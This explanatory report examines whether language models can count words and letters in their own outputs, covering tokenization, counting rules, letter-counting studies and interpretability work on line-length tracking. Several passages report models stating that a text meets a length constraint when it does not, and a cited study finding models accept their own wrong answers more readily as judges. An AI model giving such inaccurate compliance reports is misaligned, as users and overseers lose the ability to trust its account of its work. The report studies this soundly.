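# Can language models reliably verify countable properties of their own outputs?

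## What it takes for a model to count its own text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, work by continuing text. Users often want text of a definite size or shape, such as a 150-word biography, a headline under 60 characters, or a paragraph without the letter "e". These features are countable properties, which a fixed rule can count or test exactly. A constraint is a requirement that the output either meets or misses, such as "exactly 150 words".

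Models often state whether they met the constraint. A chatbot may put "(150 words)" under the biography, or answer yes when the user asks whether the length is right. Such a statement is a compliance report. Anyone can check it with an external verifier, a program outside the model that counts or tests the text by a fixed rule. A biography that runs a few words over does little harm, but counting tasks let us compare a model's report with its actual text. Most of what people ask models for, such as a sound argument or a faithful summary, has no quick and exact check, so the user may have little to go on besides the model's own account.

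### Tokens, words and letters

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list before the model receives it. The model uses those numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, write this as P(xₜ₊₁ | x≤ₜ), the probability of the token at position t+1 given all the tokens up to position t. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred of these steps.

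The generation loop doesn't keep a tally of words. To stop at 200 words, a model has to either work out the count from the tokens so far or write a running count into the text and read it back. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) explain why the written count helps in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. Counting from 1 to n takes more sequential steps as n grows, but a model passes its internal state through a fixed number of layers for each token. Written reasoning, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, gets around this limit because the model can read the last number it wrote and continue from there. Theorists have designed weights that let the same architecture count without writing anything down, but ordinary training does not produce them.

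The tokens themselves line up badly with anything a person would count. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide to the company's tokenizer software, uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!" as its example. Under o200k_base, the encoding for the model GPT-4o, the sentence splits like this, with an underscore for each space:

`t | ikt | oken | _is | _great | !`

That makes six tokens for three words and 18 characters. The first word takes up three tokens, none of which is a syllable or a meaningful part. Each space is part of the token for the word after it, and the exclamation mark is its own token. The model receives the list 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. The number 2488 stands for "oken", but it doesn't indicate that the piece has four letters. An older encoding, cl100k_base, also produces six tokens but splits the first word as `t | ik | token`.

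Token boundaries depend on how often characters occur together in sample text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats. In the textbook's toy sample, "set new new renew reset renew", the first merge joins "n" and "e", which occur together four times, and the next joins "ne" to "w". After tens of thousands of merges on real text, common words are single tokens and rare ones remain split into several.

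Tokens therefore don't convert to words at a fixed rate. The GPT-4o tokenizer treats "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence and as two when it is capitalized at the start of one. When Jurafsky and Martin run a recipe through the same tokenizer, 14 English words become 18 tokens, while the 16 words of the Spanish original become 33. The way numbers are split also varies. GPT-4o's tokenizer tends to group digits in threes, but the one in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) keeps 127 whole and splits 677 in two. Token counts can differ even between successive models from one company. When Simon Willison, a software developer, gave the same 30-page PDF to two versions of Anthropic's Claude in April 2026, the reported count was 56,482 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 60,934 for Opus 4.7.

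Yuan and colleagues had four models label the units of a text one at a time and found smaller errors for words than for tokens. They take this as a sign that models gauge length more from meaning than from the mechanics of output. Researchers still dispute how much tokenization contributes to errors in counting letters.

### What counts as a word

A count also needs a rule for what counts as one unit, and everyday language has no fixed one. Jurafsky and Martin give an English sentence that has 16 words, or 18 if punctuation marks count. "I'm" is one word if words are separated by spaces, but grammatically it is two. A short Chinese sentence about the basketball player Yao Ming reaching the finals has three words under one scholarly standard and five under another, and it has seven characters.

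Programs that count words differ in what they treat as a word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests thirteen models on very short answers, splits text at white space. *Count words*, a programming tutorial from Raku Books, defines a word as an unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores, so hyphens, apostrophes and decimal points all end a word. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models revise their drafts, uses similar runs but lets hyphens and apostrophes join them. Under these three rules, the sentence "The well-known trail isn't 3.5 miles long." has seven, ten and eight words, respectively.

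| Rule | How the sentence divides | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Split at white space | The / well-known / trail / isn't / 3.5 / miles / long. | 7 |
| Runs of letters, digits and underscores | The / well / known / trail / isn / t / 3 / 5 / miles / long | 10 |
| Runs joined at hyphens and apostrophes | The / well-known / trail / isn't / 3 / 5 / miles / long | 8 |

If the constraint was "exactly seven words", the sentence passes by one program's count and fails by two others, though none of the counts is wrong. GNU's *Counting words*, a page about the text editor Emacs, also mentions a publishers' convention of dividing the number of characters by five instead of counting words, which gives 8.4 here.

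The rule must also specify which text to count. Zhan and colleagues count everything visible, including headings and any "Here is your answer" at the start. Under their rule, the hyphen that opens a bullet point is a word if a space follows it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), a word limit may instead apply only to the main body, without the title and subsection titles. One task in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) has the model include the sentence "This text contains exactly N words" with the right numeral for N, and the sentence's own six words count toward the total.

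A model's self-reported count, the number it gives when someone asks how long its text is, can therefore differ from the program's count even when the model makes no counting error. In a paragraph of ordinary prose, different counting rules might explain a gap of a few words, but hardly one of fifty. When the constraint is exact, a few words are enough to turn a pass into a failure, so a fair test has to state its counting rule.

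### Producing, estimating, judging, reporting

Suppose a user asks for 200 words, and the model writes 180 but says it wrote 200. The model may be poor at writing to a set length, at estimating the length of existing text, or at judging whether the text meets the constraint. It may also judge correctly but report something else. These abilities are separate, and the model's claim alone does not show which of them failed.

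Producing a length is harder than it looks, at least when the model writes straight off. Zhan and colleagues asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Under the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words", eleven of their models complied 49.5% of the time on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, managed 82.3%. (The test capped answers at 120 tokens and ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, so there was little room to draft and count.)

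Yuan and colleagues attribute such misses mainly to counting. They divide producing a text into identifying the units, counting them, planning how many words each part should get, and fitting the text to the target. Planning was nearly faultless, with the planned word counts adding up to within a third of one per cent of the target. Identifying and counting the units accounted for over 90 per cent of the error.

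Yet counting ability alone doesn't determine whether a model meets a word limit. When Zhan and colleagues changed the instruction to "Avoid using any number of words other than N", compliance fell from 49.5% to 28.9%, even though the target and the counting required were the same. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 met a five-word limit under the plain wording with "Jupiter is the largest planet." Under the "avoid" wording it wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet here." Most people would give the five-word answer anyway, so the success doesn't prove that the model counted. Nor does the failure prove that it can't count. Giving models the right number isn't always enough either. Jiang and colleagues told models exactly how many words to add or remove, and several still missed the target in most cases after eight revisions.

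When a model estimates the word count of a finished text, it does not have to steer the wording towards a target, and with written reasoning it can number the words one by one. Researchers have usually measured the accuracy of these self-reported counts by mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the stated count and the correct one, whether the stated count is too high or too low. If the model states the number before the text is complete, as it can in the task with the self-announcing sentence, the number is a target instead of an estimate, and the model must write the rest of the text to match it.

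Judging whether a text meets a constraint can be easier or harder than estimating the count. No one needs a count to see that a 40-word reply falls short of "at least 500 words". An estimate that is off by three words is nearly always good enough for checking "between 150 and 250" but is of little use for "exactly 200". A wrong estimate can also lead to a correct judgement. If a model estimates that a 230-word text has 215 words, it will still correctly conclude that the text misses a target of 200. A self-check is a judgement of this kind that a model makes about its own output without outside help, and its accuracy depends as much on the constraint as on the model.

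The model must also report its count accurately. A model might reach 187 in its written reasoning and still tell the user that the text has 200 words. Another might miscount, arrive at 200 and report that number faithfully. The user reads the same sentence in both cases, but improving the model's counting would fix only the second error.

### What a compliance report is worth

A user who reads "done, exactly 200 words" mostly wants to know how likely that is to be true. Let p be the share of outputs that comply, s the chance that the model reports "complied" when the output complies, and f the chance that it reports "complied" when the output does not. A verdict that an output meets a constraint when it does not is a false acceptance, so f is the rate of false acceptance among the failures. Out of all outputs, a share ps comply and carry the report, and a share (1 − p)f fail and carry it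 too. The chance that an output with a "complied" report really complies is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, half of which comply (p = 0.5), and it recognises compliance 95% of the time (s = 0.95). It then reports "complied" for 475 of the 500 compliant texts. If it also reports "complied" for 5% of the non-compliant texts (f = 0.05), that adds 25 false reports, so 475 of its 500 favourable reports are true, or 95%. If f = 0.6, it adds 300 false reports, and only 475 of 775 favourable reports are true, or 61%. The drop comes entirely from passing more non-compliant texts, since s is the same in both cases.

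| p (invented) | s (invented) | f (invented) | Chance that a "complied" report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 68% |

When f equals s, the formula reduces to p, so the user learns nothing from the report beyond the general rate of compliance. This happens, for example, when a model always reports "complied", which makes s and f both 1. More generally, a report of "complied" multiplies the odds of compliance by s/f. That factor is 19 when f = 0.05, about 1.6 when f = 0.6, and 1 when f = s.

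The fourth row of the table can mislead, because 93% of the favourable reports are true but 90% of the texts complied anyway. Compliance rates for real constraints vary as much as those in the table. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, six models kept to a range of 8 to 12 words 89.4% of the time, so a checker that approved everything would have been right equally often. A study that gives only the share of "complied" reports that are true has not shown that the model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. To show that, the study needs to measure s and f separately, which requires testing the model on plenty of texts that fail.

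A lenient checker's rejections can be more reliable than its approvals. If half of 1,000 texts are good (p = 0.5), and the model approves 95% of the good ones (s = 0.95) and 60% of the bad ones (f = 0.6), it rejects 200 bad texts and 25 good ones. Its rejections are then correct 89% of the time, compared with 61% for its approvals.

Models may have a high f when they check their own text. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, some their own and some from the other models, in a fresh context and with the source hidden. All six accepted their own errors more readily. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for the judge's own errors. The effect may differ for word counts, where a mechanical rule applies. But suppose a model accepts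 20% of another model's failures, again an invented figure. Multiplying the odds by 2.32 gives an f of about 37% for its own failures, and multiplying by 8.53 gives about 68%. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.95, the chance that a "complied" report is true drops from 83% to 72% at the lower f and 58% at the higher. Asking the same model again may not help much, since the models in *Verification Mirage* favored their own errors even in a fresh context.

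## Counting the letters in a word

By August 2024 people were sharing screenshots of chatbots that could not count the r's in "strawberry". The word has three, but ChatGPT answered two. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces an exchange from *Inc.* magazine in which the user objected, spelled the word out and counted off each r. ChatGPT still answered two, and replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" to make it look like three.

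The question became a popular joke because it is trivial for a person, but it is also a clean test. Apart from whether to include capitals, there is no dispute about what counts as an r, unlike what counts as a word. A model checking its own text for letters faces the same task, since it also reads its own words as tokens.

### From tokens to letters

The usual explanation for the mistake is tokenization. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando et al., 2024), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned that these tokens contain zero, one and two r's, respectively, and then add those numbers. A model that has learned that "berry" contains an r, but not that it contains two, would add 0 + 1 + 1 and answer two. That would account for ChatGPT's answer, but so would outputting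 a low number without counting.

Zhang and colleagues call the knowledge of what a token contains "token awareness". Training gives each token a vector, a list of numbers adjusted as the model learns, but doesn't directly provide the token's spelling. The model can learn the spelling only from the texts it trains on. If it gets the letter count for one token wrong, its total for the word will be wrong even if it adds correctly.

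To test this, they changed the tokens by varying how the text was written. A program generated 1,000 random strings of the letters a and b in each of three length ranges. It wrote each string in four ways, all with the same correct count: run together, with spaces between the letters, with commas and spaces, and with each letter in quotation marks between commas. When the letters run together, the tokenizer usually merges two to four of them into one token. With spaces or commas, the letters are in separate tokens, but each tends to share its token with a separator. With quotation marks, each letter has its own token.

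GPT-4o mini counted the letters with and without written reasoning. For the runs with reasoning, the prompt told it to keep a running count as it went through the string. These are its accuracies for the letter a, at the shortest and longest lengths:

| How the string was written | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, written reasoning | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, written reasoning |
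|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run together | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters into their own tokens and counting in writing help much more together than alone. On the short strings, separating the letters with quotation marks raises accuracy from 30.1% to 50.7%, and counting in writing raises it to 45.7%, but doing both raises it to 96.8%. On the long strings, separating the letters makes almost no difference unless the model also counts in writing. Counting merged tokens in writing is even less accurate than answering at once. A model that misjudges the token "abaa" carries the error through to the end of its running count. The direction of the errors fits this explanation. In the long run-together strings, every wrong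 answer was too low. With quotation marks, most wrong answers were too low by only one to three, and a few were too high.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues tested only with written reasoning, did far better with merged letters. It counted the a's correctly in 86.3% of the short run-together strings and 50.6% of the long ones. Its best format separated the letters with commas and spaces, which raised accuracy on the long strings to 91.4%. Quotation marks gave cleaner tokens but only 87.3% accuracy, and the researchers suspect that the extra punctuation made the reasoning too long for the model to follow reliably.

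The experiment also used random strings of a's and b's rather than words. The word "berry" appears many times in a model's training text, sometimes spelled out, but the model has had little chance to learn which letters are in "abaa". The experiment therefore shows that a model can miscount when it hasn't learned which letters its tokens contain, but not that this is the case for ordinary words.

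### Errors where letters repeat

Fu and colleagues tested ordinary words and reached the opposite conclusion about tokenization. They gave eight models 10,000 words each, drawn at random from a list of a third of a million, and asked them to count every letter in each word without any reasoning. The prompt included one solved example, "strawberry", with its three r's. A word was marked wrong if the model miscounted any letter. GPT-4o did best, failing on 17% of the words. Four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, failed on 63% to 74%.

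They then measured how strongly features of a word correlated with errors, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The word's frequency made practically no difference. The number of tokens correlated weakly with errors (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model), and the number of letters correlated more strongly (0.40 to 0.59). The strongest predictor was the number of letters that repeated earlier ones (0.45 to 0.72). Models usually counted a letter correctly when it occurred once, but errors jumped when it occurred two or three times, mostly because the models answered too low. They seldom reported letters that were absent from the word.

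Fu and colleagues found that models make errors at similar rates whether a letter's two occurrences fall in the same token or in different tokens. If the difficulty were adding up counts across tokens, words with the occurrences in different tokens should be harder. Fu and colleagues concluded that models recognise the letters but fail to count them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

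That comparison is weaker than it looks, because similar error rates could come from two different failures that happen to be about equally common. When both r's are in "berry", the model must have learned that this one token contains two, whereas when they are in different tokens, it must have learned that each contains one and then add them. Fu and colleagues list three possible causes of error: not having learned that a token contains a doubled letter, failed addition, and a tendency to answer zero or one because most letters in most words occur that often.

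Repetition also doesn't fully explain which letters are hard. In the tests on ordinary words, common letters like "e" produced more errors than rare ones, which Fu and colleagues attributed to common letters repeating more often. But Zhang and colleagues built strings of 80 to 100 letters in which z, b, r and e were equally likely, and the common letters were still harder to count. With quotation marks and a written count, GPT-4o mini got 61.6% of the z counts right and 51.9% of the e counts. Zhang and colleagues guess that the vectors of common letters carry other meanings that interfere with counting, as with the letter "a", which is also an article.

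*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is the largest test of the question. Uzan and Pinter object to experiments that insert separators, because the separators lengthen the input and make it unlike anything in training, so they left the words unchanged. They tested seven models on two counting tasks and two locating tasks, using 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a collection of training text. The models had to reply with a number only. Counting a given letter was the easiest task, with an average accuracy of 77.3% across models and 89.5% for GPT-4o. Accuracy averaged 48.0% for counting the distinct letters in a word.

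For counting a given letter, the correlations with a correct answer came out like this:

| Property of the question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True number of occurrences | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that a high count hurts accuracy, while the number of tokens hardly matters. But the number of tokens is a crude measure of tokenization's effect. Cutting a word into more pieces makes each piece shorter and probably easier to spell, but leaves more numbers to add. The two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero even if both were large.

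Locating letters was much harder. Models found the first occurrence of a letter 43.6% of the time and the last 32.4%. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of failure was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. For weaker models, the letter's position in the word often mattered more. It makes sense that tokens matter. Counting from zero, the last r in "strawberry" is at position 8. To work that out from the tokens, a model needs the lengths of "st" and "raw", which add to 5, and the position of the last r within "berry", which is 3. Knowing that "berry" has two r's is enough to count them but not to locate them.

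### Forcing the letters apart, and what helped

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the tokenization explanation more directly. They overrode the tokenizer so that the model received the word one letter per token and the rest of the prompt as usual. They also tried separating the letters with dashes, spaces or commas. Neither method consistently improved results, and some models did worse, which Xu and Ma took as a refutation of the tokenization explanation.

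The apparent contradiction with the results for a's and b's may come from the different conditions. Xu and Ma let the models answer as usual, without telling them to keep a running count. Without that count, separate letters had helped GPT-4o mini only on short strings. The model may also have already learned the spelling of ordinary words, in which case separating the letters adds little.

In the baseline test, nine models answered questions about 500 English words, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". GPT-4o got 82.4% right, and eight smaller open models got between 27.2% and 60.8%. The letter asked about always occurred at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so the correct answer must have been "one" for at least 78% of the words. A program that always printed 1 would have beaten all eight open models and come within five points of GPT-4o. Many of the open models' errors were therefore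 on letters that occurred only once. For example, Llama 3 counted two a's in "confusable".

Accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. Across six versions, Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% and GPT-4o's from 82.4% to 93.4%. No phrasing was reliably better across the tasks. Since rewording the question can more than double Llama 3's score, the scores reflect how a model tends to answer as well as its ability to count.

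Xu and Ma found little evidence for two other popular explanations. The first is that models have seen too little text at the level of letters. When Xu and Ma gave the models movie reviews written out letter by letter and asked whether each was positive or negative, accuracy dropped only slightly. This shows that models can read spelled-out text, but not that they can count its letters. The second explanation, which has some theoretical support, is that words with more distinct letters are harder. Among words of the same length, the number of distinct letters made no clear difference, though accuracy did fall as words grew beyond ten letters.

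Written reasoning helped most. All four reasoning methods tested improved on direct answers, from asking for steps before the answer to sampling five lines of reasoning and taking the majority result. With reasoning, GPT-4o came close to 100% on all the tasks. The "confusable" example shows why this might work. Llama 3 counted two a's both when asked for only a number and when free to answer as it liked. When told to reason first, it spelled out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and found one a.

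Spelling out the word separates its letters, much as the quotation marks did for the random strings, so the model can then count them. Xu and Ma did not test spelling separately from the rest of the reasoning, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from spelling. The method also depends on the model spelling correctly, because it counts the letters in its own copy of the word.

The other remedies were patchier:

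- Further training on 10,000 letter-counting examples with worked reasoning raised Llama 3 from 34.6% to 70.4%, still below what the constant answer "one" would have scored. Its accuracy at counting distinct letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.
- Putting four or eight solved examples in the prompt helped the open models count a given letter, but made most of them worse at counting distinct letters.
- Models specialised in mathematics did no better than general ones. Models specialised in programming solved the tasks when they wrote a short Python program, and failed when they answered the same questions in prose.

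### How far the two explanations agree

If tokens hid the letters completely, a model's internal computations should contain no information about how a word is spelled. Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from the intermediate numbers a model computes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used probes to look for letter counts in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "The number of p's in apple is" immediately. The correct answers were spread evenly over one, two and three, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Before they were trained to follow instructions, the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

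Yet the probes recovered the right count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time, even for words they had not been trained on. In its final layers, the model suppressed the correct number in favour of its default answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the count but then fail to output it.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that models work out the count internally. A probe can predict a letter count fairly well from clues such as word length, since longer words have more repeated letters, even if the model hasn't counted anything. Acharya and colleagues therefore compared their probes with predictors that saw only such clues. In 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the probes for counts beat those predictors only when the researchers chose questions for which the clues were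 useless. Datta and colleagues made no such comparison, so their 80% may overstate how often a model's activations contain the finished count.

The evidence for letters is firmer. Acharya and colleagues placed words in a sentence that asked nothing about spelling. In all 16 models, they could read a word's first, last and most frequent letters from its tokens better than the clues alone allowed. About 70% of that signal was already in the token vectors, before any further processing. They could not read the word's length at the word itself any better than the clues allowed, only at the point where the model was about to answer a question about length. The models seem to store some facts about spelling with the token, but to work out a number only when a prompt calls for one.

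The strong form of the tokenization explanation, that models cannot see letters, is wrong for ordinary words. The results on random strings and locating tasks contradict the opposite claim, that tokenization hardly matters. Weaker versions of the two claims are compatible. Tokenization turns counting into recalling a word's letters and then adding them up. Recall works fairly well for familiar words and poorly for odd strings, and addition without written steps is error-prone for both. Both explanations apply to a doubled letter inside one token, like the r's in "berry", and none of these experiments can separate them there. Spelling a word out and counting the letters in writing addresses both problems, which is probably why it works better than remedies aimed at only one.

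This suggests that a ban on a letter is easier to check than a count. To check a paragraph for a banned "e", a model only has to detect whether the letter is present, which models do fairly well, at least for single words. It must also add up the occurrences if it has to confirm that a sentence contains exactly seven e's.

### Results from 2026

Current chatbots correctly count the r's in "strawberry", but this is now weak evidence that they can count letters in general. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini fail on slight variations of the question. Gemini failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and followed by a distracting parenthesis. Made-up words also caused errors, as one would expect if models rely on remembered spellings. These failures were picked from a handful of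 attempts to trip the models up, so they give no error rate. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question. However, the models could also have learned the answer from two years of jokes and articles containing it, without developers intending this.

On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's account on X announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three. In *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple 'how many "r"s...'* (2026), a reporter for the technology site TechRadar tried both words on GPT-5.5, which answered three for "strawberry" and two for "cranberry". When the reporter questioned the second answer, the model's reply acknowledged a "counting error". This is an improvement on 2024, when models stuck to wrong counts, but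 it is weak evidence of self-checking because the reporter did not also question the correct answer to see whether the model would change it.

The large studies of counting letters in words cover only older or smaller models. The newest commercial model in CharBench is GPT-4o, and the 2026 probing studies include models of at most 14 billion parameters. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested a related skill more broadly, including in more recent models. They asked 205 models to count strings of identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas, and measured each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

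Most of these models can therefore count well past the length of any ordinary word, as long as every item is the same. Counting one kind of item among others is harder. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with distractors, the immediate answers of six open models were exactly right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts the same models handled easily in uniform strings. Counting the r's in "cranberry" more closely resembles the mixed task.

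The test also bears on the dispute over tokenization. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). The items' format can therefore make a large difference to one model, but across 16 models and 11 formats it accounted for only 6% of the variation in capacity, while the choice of model accounted for 77%.

Written reasoning greatly helped models count letters in words, but on average it made no difference here. Dai and Fan ran 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Individual models gained or lost a good deal. Their explanation is that a written count needs landmarks. A model can write the letters of "strawberry" one by one and keep its place, because the word is short and its letters mostly differ.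 In a row of 200 identical a's, nothing ties the number 137 to any particular a, so the model can lose its place without any sign of it.

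## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

To count without writing anything down, a model has to gather information from many tokens into one place, which it does with attention. At each token, a component called an attention head scores the tokens it can read, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' vectors. Because the output is an average, it preserves the proportions of what the head reads but can lose the totals. Each layer has many heads and passes its results to the next.

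Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove this for a simplified model with the strings "10" and "1100". Suppose a head gives every 0 a score of a and every 1 a score of b before the weights are scaled to sum to one. In a string with n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, the zeros receive this share of the attention:

n₀a / (n₀a + n₁b)

The share is a / (a + b) for "10" and 2a / (2a + 2b) for "1100", which are equal. Every 0 therefore gets the same vector in both strings, and so does every 1. The next layer starts from identical vectors and can't separate the strings either, so adding layers doesn't help.

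The proof assumes that the model has no information about token order and that each token can read all the others, including later ones. Chatbots violate both assumptions. If each token can read only itself and earlier tokens, the first 0 in "1100" averages over two ones and a zero. That mixture never occurs in "10", so later layers can tell the strings apart. Adding a single start marker to each string would also distinguish them, because the ratio of markers to ones to zeros would be 1:1:1 for "10" and 1:2:2 for "1100".

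A separate result covers models that look only at earlier tokens. It applies when a string ends in a repeated token and information about position fades to nothing with distance. As the string grows, adding another copy of the token changes the final vector less and less. Computers store vectors with limited precision, so at some length the model can no longer distinguish the string from one with an extra copy, and it must miscount at least one of them. When Barbero and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 7B rows of ones that differed in length by one digit, the vectors came close to this limit at around 50 digits. Varied digits delayed the effect. Ordinary prose is varied and has plenty of landmarks, so neither result rules out counting its characters.

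### A line fifty characters wide

In October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, tracks the length of a line to predict where it will break. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so training data contains many examples of the task. The researchers rewrapped prose passages at widths from 15 to 150 characters, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

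One of their prompts has a width of 50 characters and stops partway through this line:

`element with atomic number 13, also called`

The next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters so far, which leaves 8. With the space before it, "aluminum" takes 9, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which takes 4 with its space and fits.

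Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku gave the line break a probability of 79% in the aluminum prompt. The model had to infer the line width from earlier lines. One of them has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so that line alone shows only that the width is between 49 and 52. "Aluminum" would have fit if the width were 51. The researchers did not establish how the model combines the evidence from several lines.

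### From token lengths to a running count

The count begins with the vectors for single tokens. When the researchers grouped Haiku's token vectors by length, from 1 to 14 characters, and averaged each group, the averages fell roughly in order around a loop. Acharya and colleagues could not determine a word's length from its tokens any better than indirect clues allowed, but they tested other models and set a stricter standard, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

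Five attention heads in the first layer first estimate the line's length. For the first few tokens of a line, each head puts its weight on the last line break. It then spreads its weight over the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number, until the line break is no longer among them. The weight on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. The head converts tokens into characters at about four per token, and adjusts if the tokens it reads are longer or shorter than average.

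One of these heads attends to the line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over as many as eight tokens. At the start of a line, its output favors a count of about 16 characters (4 tokens × 4 characters). Once the line break is out of its range, the line must have at least 12 tokens, so the output favors about 48 characters (12 × 4). This estimate is crude, but the heads switch at different points, so their summed output is much more precise than any single head's. The five heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, and eleven heads from the two layers account for 97%.

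This method estimates the count without adding up exact lengths. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the count from the model's activations after these layers, and the probes were typically off by about five characters. Some of that error may come from the probes, but the researchers took it as a sign that the count itself is noisy.

Haiku represents the count as a position on a twisting curve, rather than as a single quantity that grows with the line. The researchers found the curve by averaging Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The researchers also found ten features, patterns of activity that respond to particular stretches of the curve. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two were active, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for roughly 45 to 65. The stretches widen as the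 count rises, which suggests that the count is less precise on long lines.

A curve can keep the counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same size. To tell 41 from 42 despite the noise, the model needs some minimum gap between their vectors. With 150 such gaps along a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be far larger than those for low ones.

### Comparing the count with the width

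The line break that ends each earlier line carries information about that line's length on a similar curve. Haiku computes how much room is left using what the researchers call boundary heads, which rotate one curve relative to the other.

A simplified version with circles shows why rotation helps. It places a count of i characters at angle θi and a line width of k characters at angle θk. The head's score is the cosine of the angle between them, cos θ(k − i), which is highest when i equals k and the line is full. If the head first rotates the count forward by d steps, the score becomes cos θ(k − i − d), which is highest when d characters remain. The same head works for any width because the score depends only on the difference between k and i. If the count and the width were points on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product has no peak at any particular distance.

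Haiku's actual curves are more complicated, but the rotation aligns them nearly perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The best alignment between counts and widths was about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 after it, when the count was slightly below the width.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. One head's output was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku combines about three such heads in a layer, each with a different rotation, and one head's output changes sharply where another's barely changes. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all the amounts of remaining space that matter near the end of a line.

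Late in the network, the model combines this estimate of the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. The two quantities vary in almost perpendicular directions, so we can picture them as the axes of a graph. Words too long for the remaining space all lie on one side of a straight boundary, so the model can decide whether to break the line with a simple calculation. The researchers built a classifier based on this boundary and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, it would score the first higher 91% of the time. Some of its errors arose because Haiku had predicted the wrong next word.

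In the aluminum prompt, "aluminum" is already the likely next word, but it needs 9 characters and only 8 remain. This combination activates a feature that makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features do the reverse when a word barely fits. The model never has to turn its estimate into a numeral, and the line break is the only visible result of the calculation.

### Interfering with the counter

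A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether Haiku uses the count, the researchers erased the dimensions that hold it and, for comparison, the same number of dimensions chosen at random. Erasing the dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly changed them elsewhere.

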